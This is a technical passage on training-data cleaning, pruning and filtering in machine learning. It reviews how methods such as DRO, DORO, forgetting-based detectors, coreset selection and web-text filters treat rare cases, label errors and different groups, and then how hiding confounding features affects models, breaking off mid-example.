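Errors and neglected rare cases both tend to have a high loss. Trimming treats high-loss examples as errors and discards them, while group-robust training treats them as neglected cases and gives them more weight. Sagawa's method, described earlier, avoids the ambiguity by using group labels, but most datasets don't have any.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods that work without group labels. Instead of the average loss on the data as they are, the model minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. In one common version, called CVaR, this amounts to the average loss on the worst-fitting share α of the examples:

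CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(loss − η, 0)] / α }

The best η is the loss above which the worst fraction α of examples lies, and the CVaR is the average loss over that fraction. If every group makes up at least α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR. Reducing the CVaR therefore lowers the limit on every group's average loss, without the groups having to be identified.

Errors also count towards the share of examples with the highest loss. Suppose a dataset has 90 common examples with a loss of 0.2 each, seven rare cases with a loss of 2 each, and three mislabelled examples with a loss of 5 each.

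| What training minimises | Value | Share from rare cases | Share from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.47 | 30% | 32% |
| Loss on the worst 10% | 2.9 | 48% | 52% |
| The same, after dropping the worst 3% | 1.5 | 96% | 0% |
| The same, after dropping the worst 10% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

With plain distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), three wrong labels account for more than half of the training objective. Dropping the 3% of examples with the highest losses fixes this, but dropping 10% also removes every rare case. Dropping 3% works only because the errors have the highest losses. If the rare cases were harder to fit than the errors, dropping 3% would remove three of them and keep all the wrong labels.

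In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people with criminal records will reoffend. DRO had lower accuracy than ordinary training, even on the worst group, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. They then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 were gone. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became inaccurate and unstable again, while ordinary training was barely affected.

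Their fix, DORO, combines the two remedies, as shown in the third row of the table. At each training step, it ignores the fraction ε of the batch with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. It never removes an example permanently, so one ignored at one step can still count at a later one. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the CVaR version. The portraits are the blond and not-blond ones described earlier, and the comments come from a collection labelled for toxicity.

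| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Celebrity portraits | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO did better than DRO on all three, although the margins of error overlap for the comments. But it is very sensitive to ε, the share of examples it ignores. On the portraits, worst-group accuracy was highest when ε was 0.5% and fell when ε was much larger. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the examples are faulty. The smallest group in their portrait data is about 0.8% of the total, so ignoring 1% could remove the whole group if its members were the hardest to fit.

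Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels. The method therefore doesn't need group labels during training, but picking ε still requires them. *DORO* also proves limits on the error of the ideal solution, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach that solution and can fail even at estimating a mean from data with outliers.

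### Removing outliers before adding weight

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried the same combination on text. They started from a method called Just Train Twice, which trains a model, gives extra weight to the training examples it got wrong, and trains again. Their version first takes the outliers out of the set of wrongly classified examples. It measures how far an example x lies from the average μ of its class, allowing for the spread Σ of the class in each direction:

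distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the network's internal representation of the text, not the text itself.

Negation is a confounding feature in two datasets used to study this problem, FEVER and MultiNLI. In FEVER, a model has to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. Of the training claims that contain a word such as "not" or "never", 86% are refuted, so a model can learn to reject any negated claim. Models do worst on negated claims that the evidence supports, which make up 1,267 of about 178,000 training examples. In MultiNLI, the model makes a similar judgement about pairs of sentences.

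| | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Extra weight on all mistakes | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Outliers removed first | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

Removing outliers helped the worst group in MultiNLI but not in FEVER. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of the FEVER outliers by hand and found 24 annotation errors, compared with one among 100 other examples. In MultiNLI they found ten errors among the outliers and four among the other examples. The outliers contained more errors, but in both datasets the researchers noticed no annotation error in at least three-quarters of those they checked. Most of the FEVER outliers also came from the "supports" class, which includes the worst group, so the filter may have withheld extra weight from some of that group's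 examples. In MultiNLI it flagged hardly any examples from the worst group, which may explain the difference in results.

### Watching what a model forgets

Errors and rare cases can both have a high loss at a given point in training, but they can behave differently over time. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split the training data at random into halves A and B. They trained a network on A until it got every example right, then continued training on B alone and recorded, for each example in A, the point after which the network always got it wrong.

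When a network was trained on one part of a dataset (A) and then on another (B), it forgot the mislabelled examples in A first. If A contains a cat labelled "dog", B contains many ordinary cats with the right label, and training on those soon corrects the network's prediction. The network remembers a rare case for longer, because B contains little that resembles it and so does little to change the prediction. The network learns examples that are merely complicated, such as a photograph in a dataset of mostly simple digits, slowly but tends not to forget them.

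Combining learning time and forgetting time therefore gives more information than either alone. An example learned late is probably an error if the network forgets it quickly, but more likely to be a rare case if the network forgets it slowly. To test this, Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the examples random wrong labels. The table shows the chance that each measure ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, where guessing would score 0.5.

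| Dataset | How late the network learns it | How soon it forgets it | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Simpler measures sometimes do as well. The model's average confidence in the recorded label during the first round of training scored 0.95 on the ten-category photographs, slightly better than forgetting time alone. But false alarms matter as well as the ranking. When Maini and colleagues deleted the examples that the network learned last, accuracy fell further than with random deletions, which means that many of those examples were useful. Deleting the examples it forgot first improved accuracy when some labels were wrong, and did less harm than random deletion when no labels were wrong.

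A detector with a score of 0.94 still makes many mistakes. One that caught 80% of the errors and flagged 9% of the correct examples would score roughly that. At the experiment's error rate of 10%, about half of its flags would be wrong. At an error rate of 3.3%, more than three-quarters would be wrong, which is similar to what happens when pruning removes the hardest examples.

The method also depends on the second round of training changing the network fast enough that it forgets some examples, but not so fast that it forgets them all. Systematic errors are a problem too. If an annotator consistently labels wolves as "dogs", half B contains the same mistake, so training on that half doesn't push the network to forget the wrong label.

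Feldman's argument still applies to this method. The method works on errors in common kinds of example, because other examples of the same kind can contradict them. If the only photograph of a rare bird has the wrong label, half B contains nothing to correct it, and the network will forget the wrong label as slowly as it would forget the right one.

Many methods for noisy labels don't try to tell errors from rare cases. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) lists three well-known ones that treat examples with a small loss as clean. Newer methods, several of which *CARE* (2026) describes, try to allow for rare classes. One accepts some high-loss examples as clean, and another uses two separate measures because wrong labels can make a rare class look common. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Li, Luo and colleagues complain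 that research on memorisation still groups unusual but valid examples with noise. They recommend treating rare classes, unusual examples within a class, and errors as separate problems.

### Getting information from outside the dataset

A singleton's label is easier to judge with a second opinion. Suppose 81% of singleton labels are right, as in the earlier calculation, and an independent annotator chooses correctly between two labels 90% of the time. If the annotator agrees with the recorded label, the chance that it is right rises to

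(0.81 × 0.9) / (0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1) ≈ 97%

If the annotator disagrees, it falls to about 32%, which is a reason to look again but hardly proof of an error. The calculation also assumes that the two annotators make independent mistakes, but an unusual picture may well mislead both in the same way.

More data can show whether a correct singleton belongs to a kind worth learning, which a second annotator can't. In the mixture of 1,000 examples described earlier, suppose the makers collect another 1,000. Of the 184 useful kinds that had appeared once, about 116 will turn up again. Of the 500 nearly useless ones, probably at most one will. If the makers had deleted all the singletons after the first round, they would have no record that these 116 kinds had appeared before, and many would look like singletons again.

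## Which groups lose when datasets are cleaned, pruned or filtered?

Cleaning may hurt small and disadvantaged groups most, since software can mistake rare cases for errors, but the evidence for this is mixed. Automated cleaning of records about people often widens one gap between groups while narrowing another. Pruning that keeps only the easiest examples usually hurts the group the model performs worst on. Web filters can lower or raise the share of text about women, depending on how they work.

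### Do data errors follow group lines?

Guha and colleagues ran their error detectors on five public datasets and compared how often each group was flagged.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,844 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| Folk (California census data, 2018) | 378,817 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| Credit | 150,000 | Good credit score | Age |
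| German credit | 1,000 | Good credit score | Age, sex |
| Heart | 70,000 | Heart disease | Sex, age |

Following earlier work, the study treated men, white people and older people as the privileged groups. The age cutoffs were 25, 30 and 45, so "older" does not mean elderly. The study also compared people in two privileged groups with people in neither, for example white men with Black women.

Flagged errors were not generally associated with group membership. Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons, while label errors were flagged more often in the privileged group in most comparisons. Outlier flags showed no consistent pattern, and some datasets had a gap under one detector but not another.

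No corrected version of these datasets exists, so nobody can check which flagged values are really errors. Errors may be spread evenly across groups, or, as Guha and colleagues suggest, the detectors may mostly catch the kinds of error that affect the majority and miss the rest. Missing values are the only kind of error that a program can always detect, and the only kind that was more common in disadvantaged groups. This fits their suggestion but doesn't prove it.

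### What cleaning did to fairness

The researchers then trained 26,400 models of three standard types, some on the raw data and some on cleaned data. For each combination of dataset, model, error type and repair, they drew 20 random samples of up to 15,000 records and trained five models on each. They measured three gaps between the groups. For a lender, these are

recall gap = P(approved | would repay, privileged) − P(approved | would repay, disadvantaged)

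precision gap = P(would repay | approved, privileged) − P(would repay | approved, disadvantaged)

approval gap = P(approved | privileged) − P(approved | disadvantaged)

Researchers call a recall gap of zero "equal opportunity", a precision gap of zero "predictive parity" and an approval gap of zero "demographic parity". Applicants who would repay the loan care most about recall, while the lender cares about precision.

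The table gives Guha and colleagues' results for groups defined by a single trait. In the remaining tests, the change was not statistically significant.

| Repair | Recall gap wider / narrower | Precision gap wider / narrower | Accuracy worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values (108 tests) | 37% / 15% | 22% / 31% | 13% / 44% |
| Replacing outliers (189 tests) | 49% / 4% | 24% / 15% | 48% / 22% |
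| Flipping suspect labels (21 tests) | 5% / 81% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 62% |

Outlier repair had no significant effect on fairness in 55% of tests across the recall and precision gaps combined. On the recall gap alone, it harmed fairness about as often as it had no significant effect, and it hardly ever helped. When the tests compared people privileged on two traits with people privileged on neither, repair had no significant effect in over 60% of tests for each gap. The quartile rule harmed fairness more often than the other two detectors, probably because it wrongly flagged so many records.

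Outlier repair here means replacing an extreme value with a typical one, so these figures don't show the effect of deleting the whole row. The researchers also repaired the test data the same way, so a model might judge an applicant with a genuine but very high income as if that income were average.

The missing-value tests do involve deletion, because the models trained without cleaning had to drop every incomplete row. Filling in the missing values instead widened the recall gap more than twice as often as it narrowed it, even though disadvantaged groups have more incomplete rows and would be expected to suffer more from deletion. For people disadvantaged on two traits, filling in helped slightly more often than it harmed. For categorical columns, the best method was to label missing values as "missing", which improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for the alternative. A missing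 value can be informative, as in the California data, where occupation is missing for people under 18.

Flipping suspect labels had the strongest effects. It usually narrowed the recall gap but widened the precision gap, and it widened the approval gap in over 75% of cases.

| | Privileged, before | Privileged, after | Disadvantaged, before | Disadvantaged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
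| Would repay | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved | 100 | 125 | 30 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 80 | 95 | 24 | 34 |

After cleaning, the lender's model approves more applicants from both groups and makes 47 mistakes instead of 62. The recall gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. But precision, which was 80% in both groups, is now 76% in one and 85% in the other, and the approval gap grows from 20 points to 22.5. Whether the cleaning was fair depends on which gap matters most for the decision.

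Choosing the cleaning method carefully can avoid much of the harm. Guha and colleagues examined 60 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure. At least one cleaning method left fairness no worse in 53 of them, and at least one improved it in 30. At least one improved both fairness and accuracy in only 17.

Their study reused the software behind *CleanML*, and the researchers found a bug in it that sometimes attached scores to the wrong cleaning method. Both teams fixed the bug, but some of the comparisons published in 2019 may be less reliable than they look.

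### Why detectors flag some groups more than others

The outlier flags are inconsistent partly because the detectors compare a point with different things. In Ding and colleagues' simulation, this led the isolation forest to flag the smaller group disproportionately and the nearest-neighbour detector to do the same to the larger one.

The forest's random cuts can fall anywhere in the range of a feature, so

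P(the cut separates two neighbouring points) = distance between them / range of the data

If members of a small group lie 4 units apart and members of a large group lie 1 unit apart, a cut is four times as likely to fall between two neighbours in the small group. The small group's members therefore get higher outlier scores.

The nearest-neighbour detector roughly divides a point's distance from its neighbours by the usual distance between those neighbours. A true outlier 8 units from its own group scores about 8/1 = 8 in the large group, where points are about 1 unit apart, but 8/4 = 2 in the small group, where they are about 4 units apart. The detector therefore detects the large group's outliers more easily, and more of its flags fall in that group.

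Ding and colleagues also tested a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each record, then flags the badly reconstructed ones as outliers. A small group contributes little to the training loss, so the network learns to reconstruct its records less well and flags them more often. A fourth detector, FairOD, adds a penalty for flagging groups at different rates. The penalty kept the two groups roughly level when they differed only in size.

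The researchers then distorted one group's data in three other ways:

- When they deleted only that group's true outliers, all four detectors flagged more of its members than it had outliers left, so a larger share of those flags were wrong.
- When they added noise to its measurements, the detectors coped well if the true outliers formed a cluster. If the outliers were scattered, the noisy group suffered more false alarms.
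- When they disguised some of its members as members of the other group, the distorted group broke up into small clusters. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged these clusters so heavily that it eventually stopped flagging anyone in the other group. FairOD also raised more false alarms in the distorted group.

No detector was consistently the best. More importantly, groups can differ in these ways without any fault in the data. One group may be smaller or more varied than another, or made up of several distinct communities. Better data collection would not remove such differences, so a curator would still need to check whom the detector flags. However, the simulated groups were very tidy and differed widely on a third of the features. Real groups overlap more, so the gaps might be smaller.

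### Pruning and difficult classes

Pruning research usually measures harm to classes, such as categories of photograph, instead of groups of people. *DRoP* (Vysogorets and colleagues, 2024) tested common pruning methods on two image collections. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, removed the most examples from the classes on which a model trained on all the data was already least accurate. Average accuracy remained high even though accuracy on the weakest classes collapsed. *DRoP* proposes setting a quota of examples to keep from each class, with larger quotas for classes on which the model does badly.

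Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, recalculate the quotas after each pass through the training data. If class j makes up a share pⱼ of the data and its examples have a total loss of Eⱼ, then

number kept from class j = budget × √(pⱼEⱼ) / Σ √(pₖEₖ)

If one class has 900 examples with an average loss of 0.1 and another has 100 examples with an average loss of 0.9, both have a total loss of 90. RCAP divides its budget in proportion to the square root of each class's share of the data times its total loss, which is √(0.9 × 90) = 9 for the large class and √(0.1 × 90) = 3 for the small one. With a budget of 100 examples, it takes 75 from the large class and 25 from the small one. Random selection would take about ten from the small class.

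Within each class, RCAP favours examples with a high loss. Mislabelled examples also have high losses, so RCAP limits how often it picks them by capping each loss at the highest value seen in that class before training.

The table shows accuracy on the worst class when each training pass uses only 10% of the data. The fixed quotas come from *DRoP*.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10%, redrawn each pass | Fixed class quotas | RCAP |
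|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 categories | 91.1% | 80.5% | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet | 20.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Celebrity portraits | 90.1% | 84.3% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 69.7% | 0.7% | 65.1% | 68.5% |

The average is most misleading in the last row, where a model trained on a random tenth of iNaturalist averaged 70% accuracy across the classes but got almost everything in the worst class wrong. The largest class has 196,613 images and the smallest has 381, so a random tenth contains only about 38 images from the smallest.

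RCAP never permanently deletes an example, so anything it leaves out of one pass can return in the next. That probably explains part of its advantage over fixed subsets, but it also requires keeping the whole dataset. Its groups appear to be the classes themselves. On the bird photographs, it compares waterbirds with landbirds, not waterbirds over water with waterbirds over land. The results therefore don't show whether it protects examples that contradict a confounding feature.

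### Pruning when a confounding feature is present

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied exactly those examples. They used ten datasets with known confounding features, five ways of scoring examples and five rules for choosing among the scores. To measure how skewed a subset is, they compare how often a feature a appears within a class y with how often it appears overall:

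bias level = the largest value of P(a | y) / P(a)

Suppose a subset has equal numbers of waterbird and landbird pictures, and 95% of each show the bird on its usual background. Water then appears in 95% of the waterbird pictures but only half of all pictures, and the bias level is the ratio of the two, 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. It would be 1 if background and bird type were unrelated.

The hardest examples tend to be those that contradict the confounding feature, such as a waterbird on land. In one set of car pictures, keeping the hardest 10% lowered the bias level to 1.54, keeping the easiest 10% raised it to 2.0, and keeping a random 10% gave 1.92. The difficulty score is the one described earlier, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with the recorded label. When researchers selected from the same pictures using scores based on distances in a general-purpose image network, the bias level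 hardly changed, whichever examples they kept.

A less skewed subset often gave better worst-group accuracy too. The table shows four of the ten datasets, with 40% of the examples kept.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| Cars, with background as the confounding feature | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 64.0% |
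| Online comments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| Celebrity portraits | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Keeping the easiest examples did worse than random selection on nine of the ten. Keeping the hardest did better than random on six, the same on one and worse on three. So the bias level is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict the result reliably.

A subset's bias level predicts worst-group accuracy even less well when the subset is very small. At 2% and 5% of Waterbirds, for example, the hardest examples had the lowest bias level but gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Dropping the hardest 3% before selecting made the subset more skewed but improved worst-group accuracy. Choosing examples of medium difficulty also improved worst-group accuracy at these sizes, but lowered it at 10%.

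Dharmasiri and colleagues built several subsets with the same number of examples from each group, and so the same bias level, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of balance. Subsets made of each group's hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy equal to or lower than that of subsets chosen at random within each group.

A likely reason is that a 2% subset of Waterbirds has only 96 pictures. If they are the strangest 24 from each group, some may have wrong labels, and the model trains on few ordinary birds of any kind. A curator therefore needs to know whether the examples that survive pruning are typical of their group, as well as how many there are. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping difficult examples only if the subset is large enough to match a random subset of the same size on average accuracy.

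### Word lists and quality filters for web text

Developers of language models filter web pages for offensive content as well as for quality. The C4 dataset, made in 2019 for Google's T5 model, excluded every page containing any word on a blocklist, which included ordinary words such as "sex". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to an attempt to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The paper compares C4 with a version made without the list and finds that the list also removed harmless text by and about gay people, sex educators and others.

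Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. They matched people named in the text to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded each person's sex and origin. The "post-colonial" origin category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

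| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words (the one C4 used) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on upvoted web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of the word list and the toxicity classifier, but the quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By a calculation from the reported figures, the word list lowers their share to 21.2%, while the filter based on upvoted pages raises it to 24.7%.

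The word list does more damage when it removes whole pages, as it did for C4. If each sentence about a Western woman has a 4.2% chance of containing a listed word, a page of ten such sentences has a 35% chance of containing at least one, compared with 21% for a page about Western men. The true rates are probably lower, because listed words tend to cluster on the same pages.

Quality filters can also favour certain writers, whoever the text is about. They keep pages that resemble a chosen collection, so that choice determines what counts as good writing. For GPT-3, the collection included Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a set of pages from Reddit links with at least three upvotes. A page in a dialect that rarely appears in those sources will tend to score badly, however well written it is. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined how 16 filters, including newer ones that use a language model to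 grade each page, affect African American Language. It found the dialect better represented in C4's unfiltered text. The paper used an automatic classifier to identify the dialect, and such classifiers can make mistakes.

### What a flag rate can hide

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for training data: the word list used for C4, a list of slurs, and two classifiers. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

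These rates are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, not of all sentences that mention a group. Suppose two groups are each mentioned in 10,000 sentences, and the filters together flag 100 about group A and 200 about group B. If the word list flags 77 of the 100 and 97 of the 200, its rate is 77% for A and 48.5% for B, even though group B loses more sentences. Finding out which group loses more would require dividing by all the sentences that mention each group.

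The results also depend on the filter. The slur list flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, because it doesn't contain the relevant vocabulary. The word list flagged 99.3% of the sampled sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Such a high rate from a list of sexual words suggests that many of these sentences came from pornographic advertising, though the audit did not establish this.

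Both audits cover only English text. Neither compares age groups, so they can't show whether filters remove more text by or about elderly people. Many developers also don't disclose their filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, the technical reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not describe any such filtering.

### Filtering images for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post, describes a filter that skewed an image generator and a way to correct the skew. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and removed whatever they flagged. It set the cutoff to catch nearly all the bad images, accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of several hundred million images, and most of those removed did not break OpenAI's rules.

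OpenAI compared two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one trained on the original data and one on the filtered data. Asked for "a ceo", the first drew more men than women, and the second drew almost only men. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspects that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave similar reasons.

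The change in the captions looks too small to explain the change in the pictures. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would still account for 48% of their combined uses after filtering. The filter may have removed pictures of women at work at a higher than average rate, or the generator may have exaggerated a small change in the data. Word counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a small change in a dataset doesn't prove that its effect on the generated pictures will be small.

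To correct the skew, OpenAI gave each remaining image a weight. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the original and filtered datasets, to guess which dataset an image came from. The weight is

w(x) = P(original | x) / P(filtered | x)

This works because the two datasets supply equal numbers of images, so the ratio equals the frequency of x in the original data divided by its frequency in the filtered data. This is the same correction used for dangerous driving scenes. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from an evenly split dataset, so each remaining dog has to count twice as much as each remaining cat.

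OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier for this because the aim was to detect broad categories that had become scarcer, and a powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule instead. With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within about 1% of their original values, and the generator's images became much closer to those of the model trained on unfiltered data.

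However, weights add no new pictures, so they can't bring back a kind that the filter removed entirely. The method is also designed only to match the original data, in which pictures of a "ceo" already skewed towards men.

### Filters also remove abuse

A group doesn't necessarily lose when filters remove text about it. Some of what they remove is abuse, spam or pornography that degrades the group, and a model trained on it could learn to describe people in the same way. By this reasoning, a filter that removes more sexual images of women may benefit them. The filtered version of GLIDE produced fewer explicit pictures.

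Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences and name the harm in keeping or removing each one. The table shows how many sentences fell under each main reason.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Treats people as sexual objects by race | 32 | Represents the group | 37 |
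| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Practical information | 76 |

The students found harm in both removing and keeping text. For sentences about sex work, they gave more reasons to remove than to keep. But they would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, including one from a review that praised a film's African American drag queen. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the filters' error rate. Two students also can't speak for the groups concerned, and these two agreed with each other only moderately.

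The case for removing abuse is therefore stronger than the case for using word lists to do it. Word lists don't distinguish an insult from a quotation of one, and they miss abuse phrased in polite words. For example, all four filters passed an advertisement that the students marked for removal because it treated sex workers as objects.

A developer can also combine removal with reweighting, as OpenAI did, to keep abusive material out without leaving the group underrepresented. But this works only if enough of the non-abusive text remains after filtering. If the filter removes a transgender writer's account of being harassed along with the harassment itself, giving more weight to the remaining text will not restore it.

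## Does removing a confounding feature remove its influence?

A toxicity filter may learn to link the word "gay" with abuse. Instead of deleting every comment that contains the word, developers can hide the word from the filter, delete only the examples that teach the filter to rely on it, or balance the data so that the word no longer predicts the label. All three methods can leave some of the word's influence in place. Hiding a feature can also make a model less accurate, even when the feature adds no information beyond the other features.

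### Hiding a feature

Khani and Liang show how hiding can do harm in an example with a single training case. Two features, z₁ and z₂, fully determine the target y, and the confounding feature s is a mixture of the same two:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + a·z₂

where a is a fixed number. The training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many models fit this case perfectly, since it gives no information about z₂. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the model with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier research found that common training methods tend to do so.

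Without s, the weight on z₁ has to be 2, and the smallest possible weight on z₂ is 0:

prediction = 2z₁

With s, the model can divide the 2 between z₁ and s. Weights of 1 and 1 also fit the training case, and their squares add up to 2 instead of 4, so training prefers them:

prediction = z₁ + s = 2z₁ + a·z₂

The model now gives z₂ a weight of a, although z₂ was zero in the only case it trained on. The true weight is 2, so the result depends on how close a is to 2.

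| a | Error when z₂ = 1, using s | Error when z₂ = 1, s hidden | Hiding s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | does harm |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | does harm |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | helps |

Hiding s is harmful whenever a is between 0 and 4. In effect, the model uses s to estimate a feature that the training data don't cover, and hiding s replaces that estimate with zero.

Removing the same feature can help one group and harm another. Suppose y also depends on a third feature, so that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, while s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. If the training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, the model that uses s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

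| Test case | Right answer | Prediction using s | Prediction with s hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Hiding s makes the model worse for people who differ from the training case in z₂ and better for people who differ in z₃. The training data can't show which group will be more common when the model is used.

Hiding one confounding feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose the target and training case are the same as before, but there are two confounding features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. A model trained on z₁ and both confounding features gives each of the three a weight of 2/3. If the developers hide s₂, the weight on s₁ rises to 1, and the model's implied weight on z₂ moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2.

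All these examples have fewer training cases than features. Khani and Liang also joined handwritten digits in pairs and had a model read the left-hand digit, which the right-hand one usually matched. Hiding the label of the right-hand digit lowered average accuracy, but the drop shrank as they added training data.

### Earrings and identity terms

Khani and Liang then tested hiding a feature, using the celebrity portraits. They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The network received either the photograph alone or the photograph and a separate tag that recorded whether the person was wearing earrings. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

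| Group | Share of portraits | Accuracy with the tag | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by a point, but the worst group gained almost 26 points. Accuracy fell among people for whom earrings had predicted the right answer. A developer who cares about worst-group accuracy would count this as a success. In a related test, a network had tags for both earrings and hair colour. Removing the hair-colour tag lowered accuracy on people who wore only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. The theory of two confounding features predicts this drop, although the effect was small.

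In a test on toxic comment classification, Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a single placeholder. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 percentage points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing the word fell by 40 points.

The filter lost accuracy but became more consistent across identities. The gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 for toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 for harmless ones. Some of the lost accuracy was unavoidable, because certain comments are abusive about one identity and harmless about another, and the placeholder hides which identity is meant. Some of the apparent loss came from mislabelled comments. Human raters had labelled "username is gay" as toxic, for example, so a filter that lets it through is marked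 wrong.

Unlabelled data can recover some of the accuracy. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings tag to label 50,000 more portraits, then trained a new network on those labels without the tag. The new network reached 83.2% on average and 58.7% on the worst group, keeping nearly all of both benefits. On the comments, the method recovered only about half of the lost point. In the linear theory, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the one that uses s, including the bad ones when a is −1, but changing s alone cannot change its predictions.

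### Proxies

Removing a feature doesn't work well if the model can recover it from other inputs. The network without the earrings tag still had the photograph, in which earrings are often visible. In records about people, the model usually recovers the removed trait from a feature correlated with it, which researchers call a proxy.

Suppose a lender's staff used to approve 70% of applicants from group A and 50% from an equally large and equally reliable group B. The lender trains a model on these decisions and hides the applicants' group. But 80% of group A and only 20% of group B live north of the river, so a model that sees the address learns these approval rates:

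north: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

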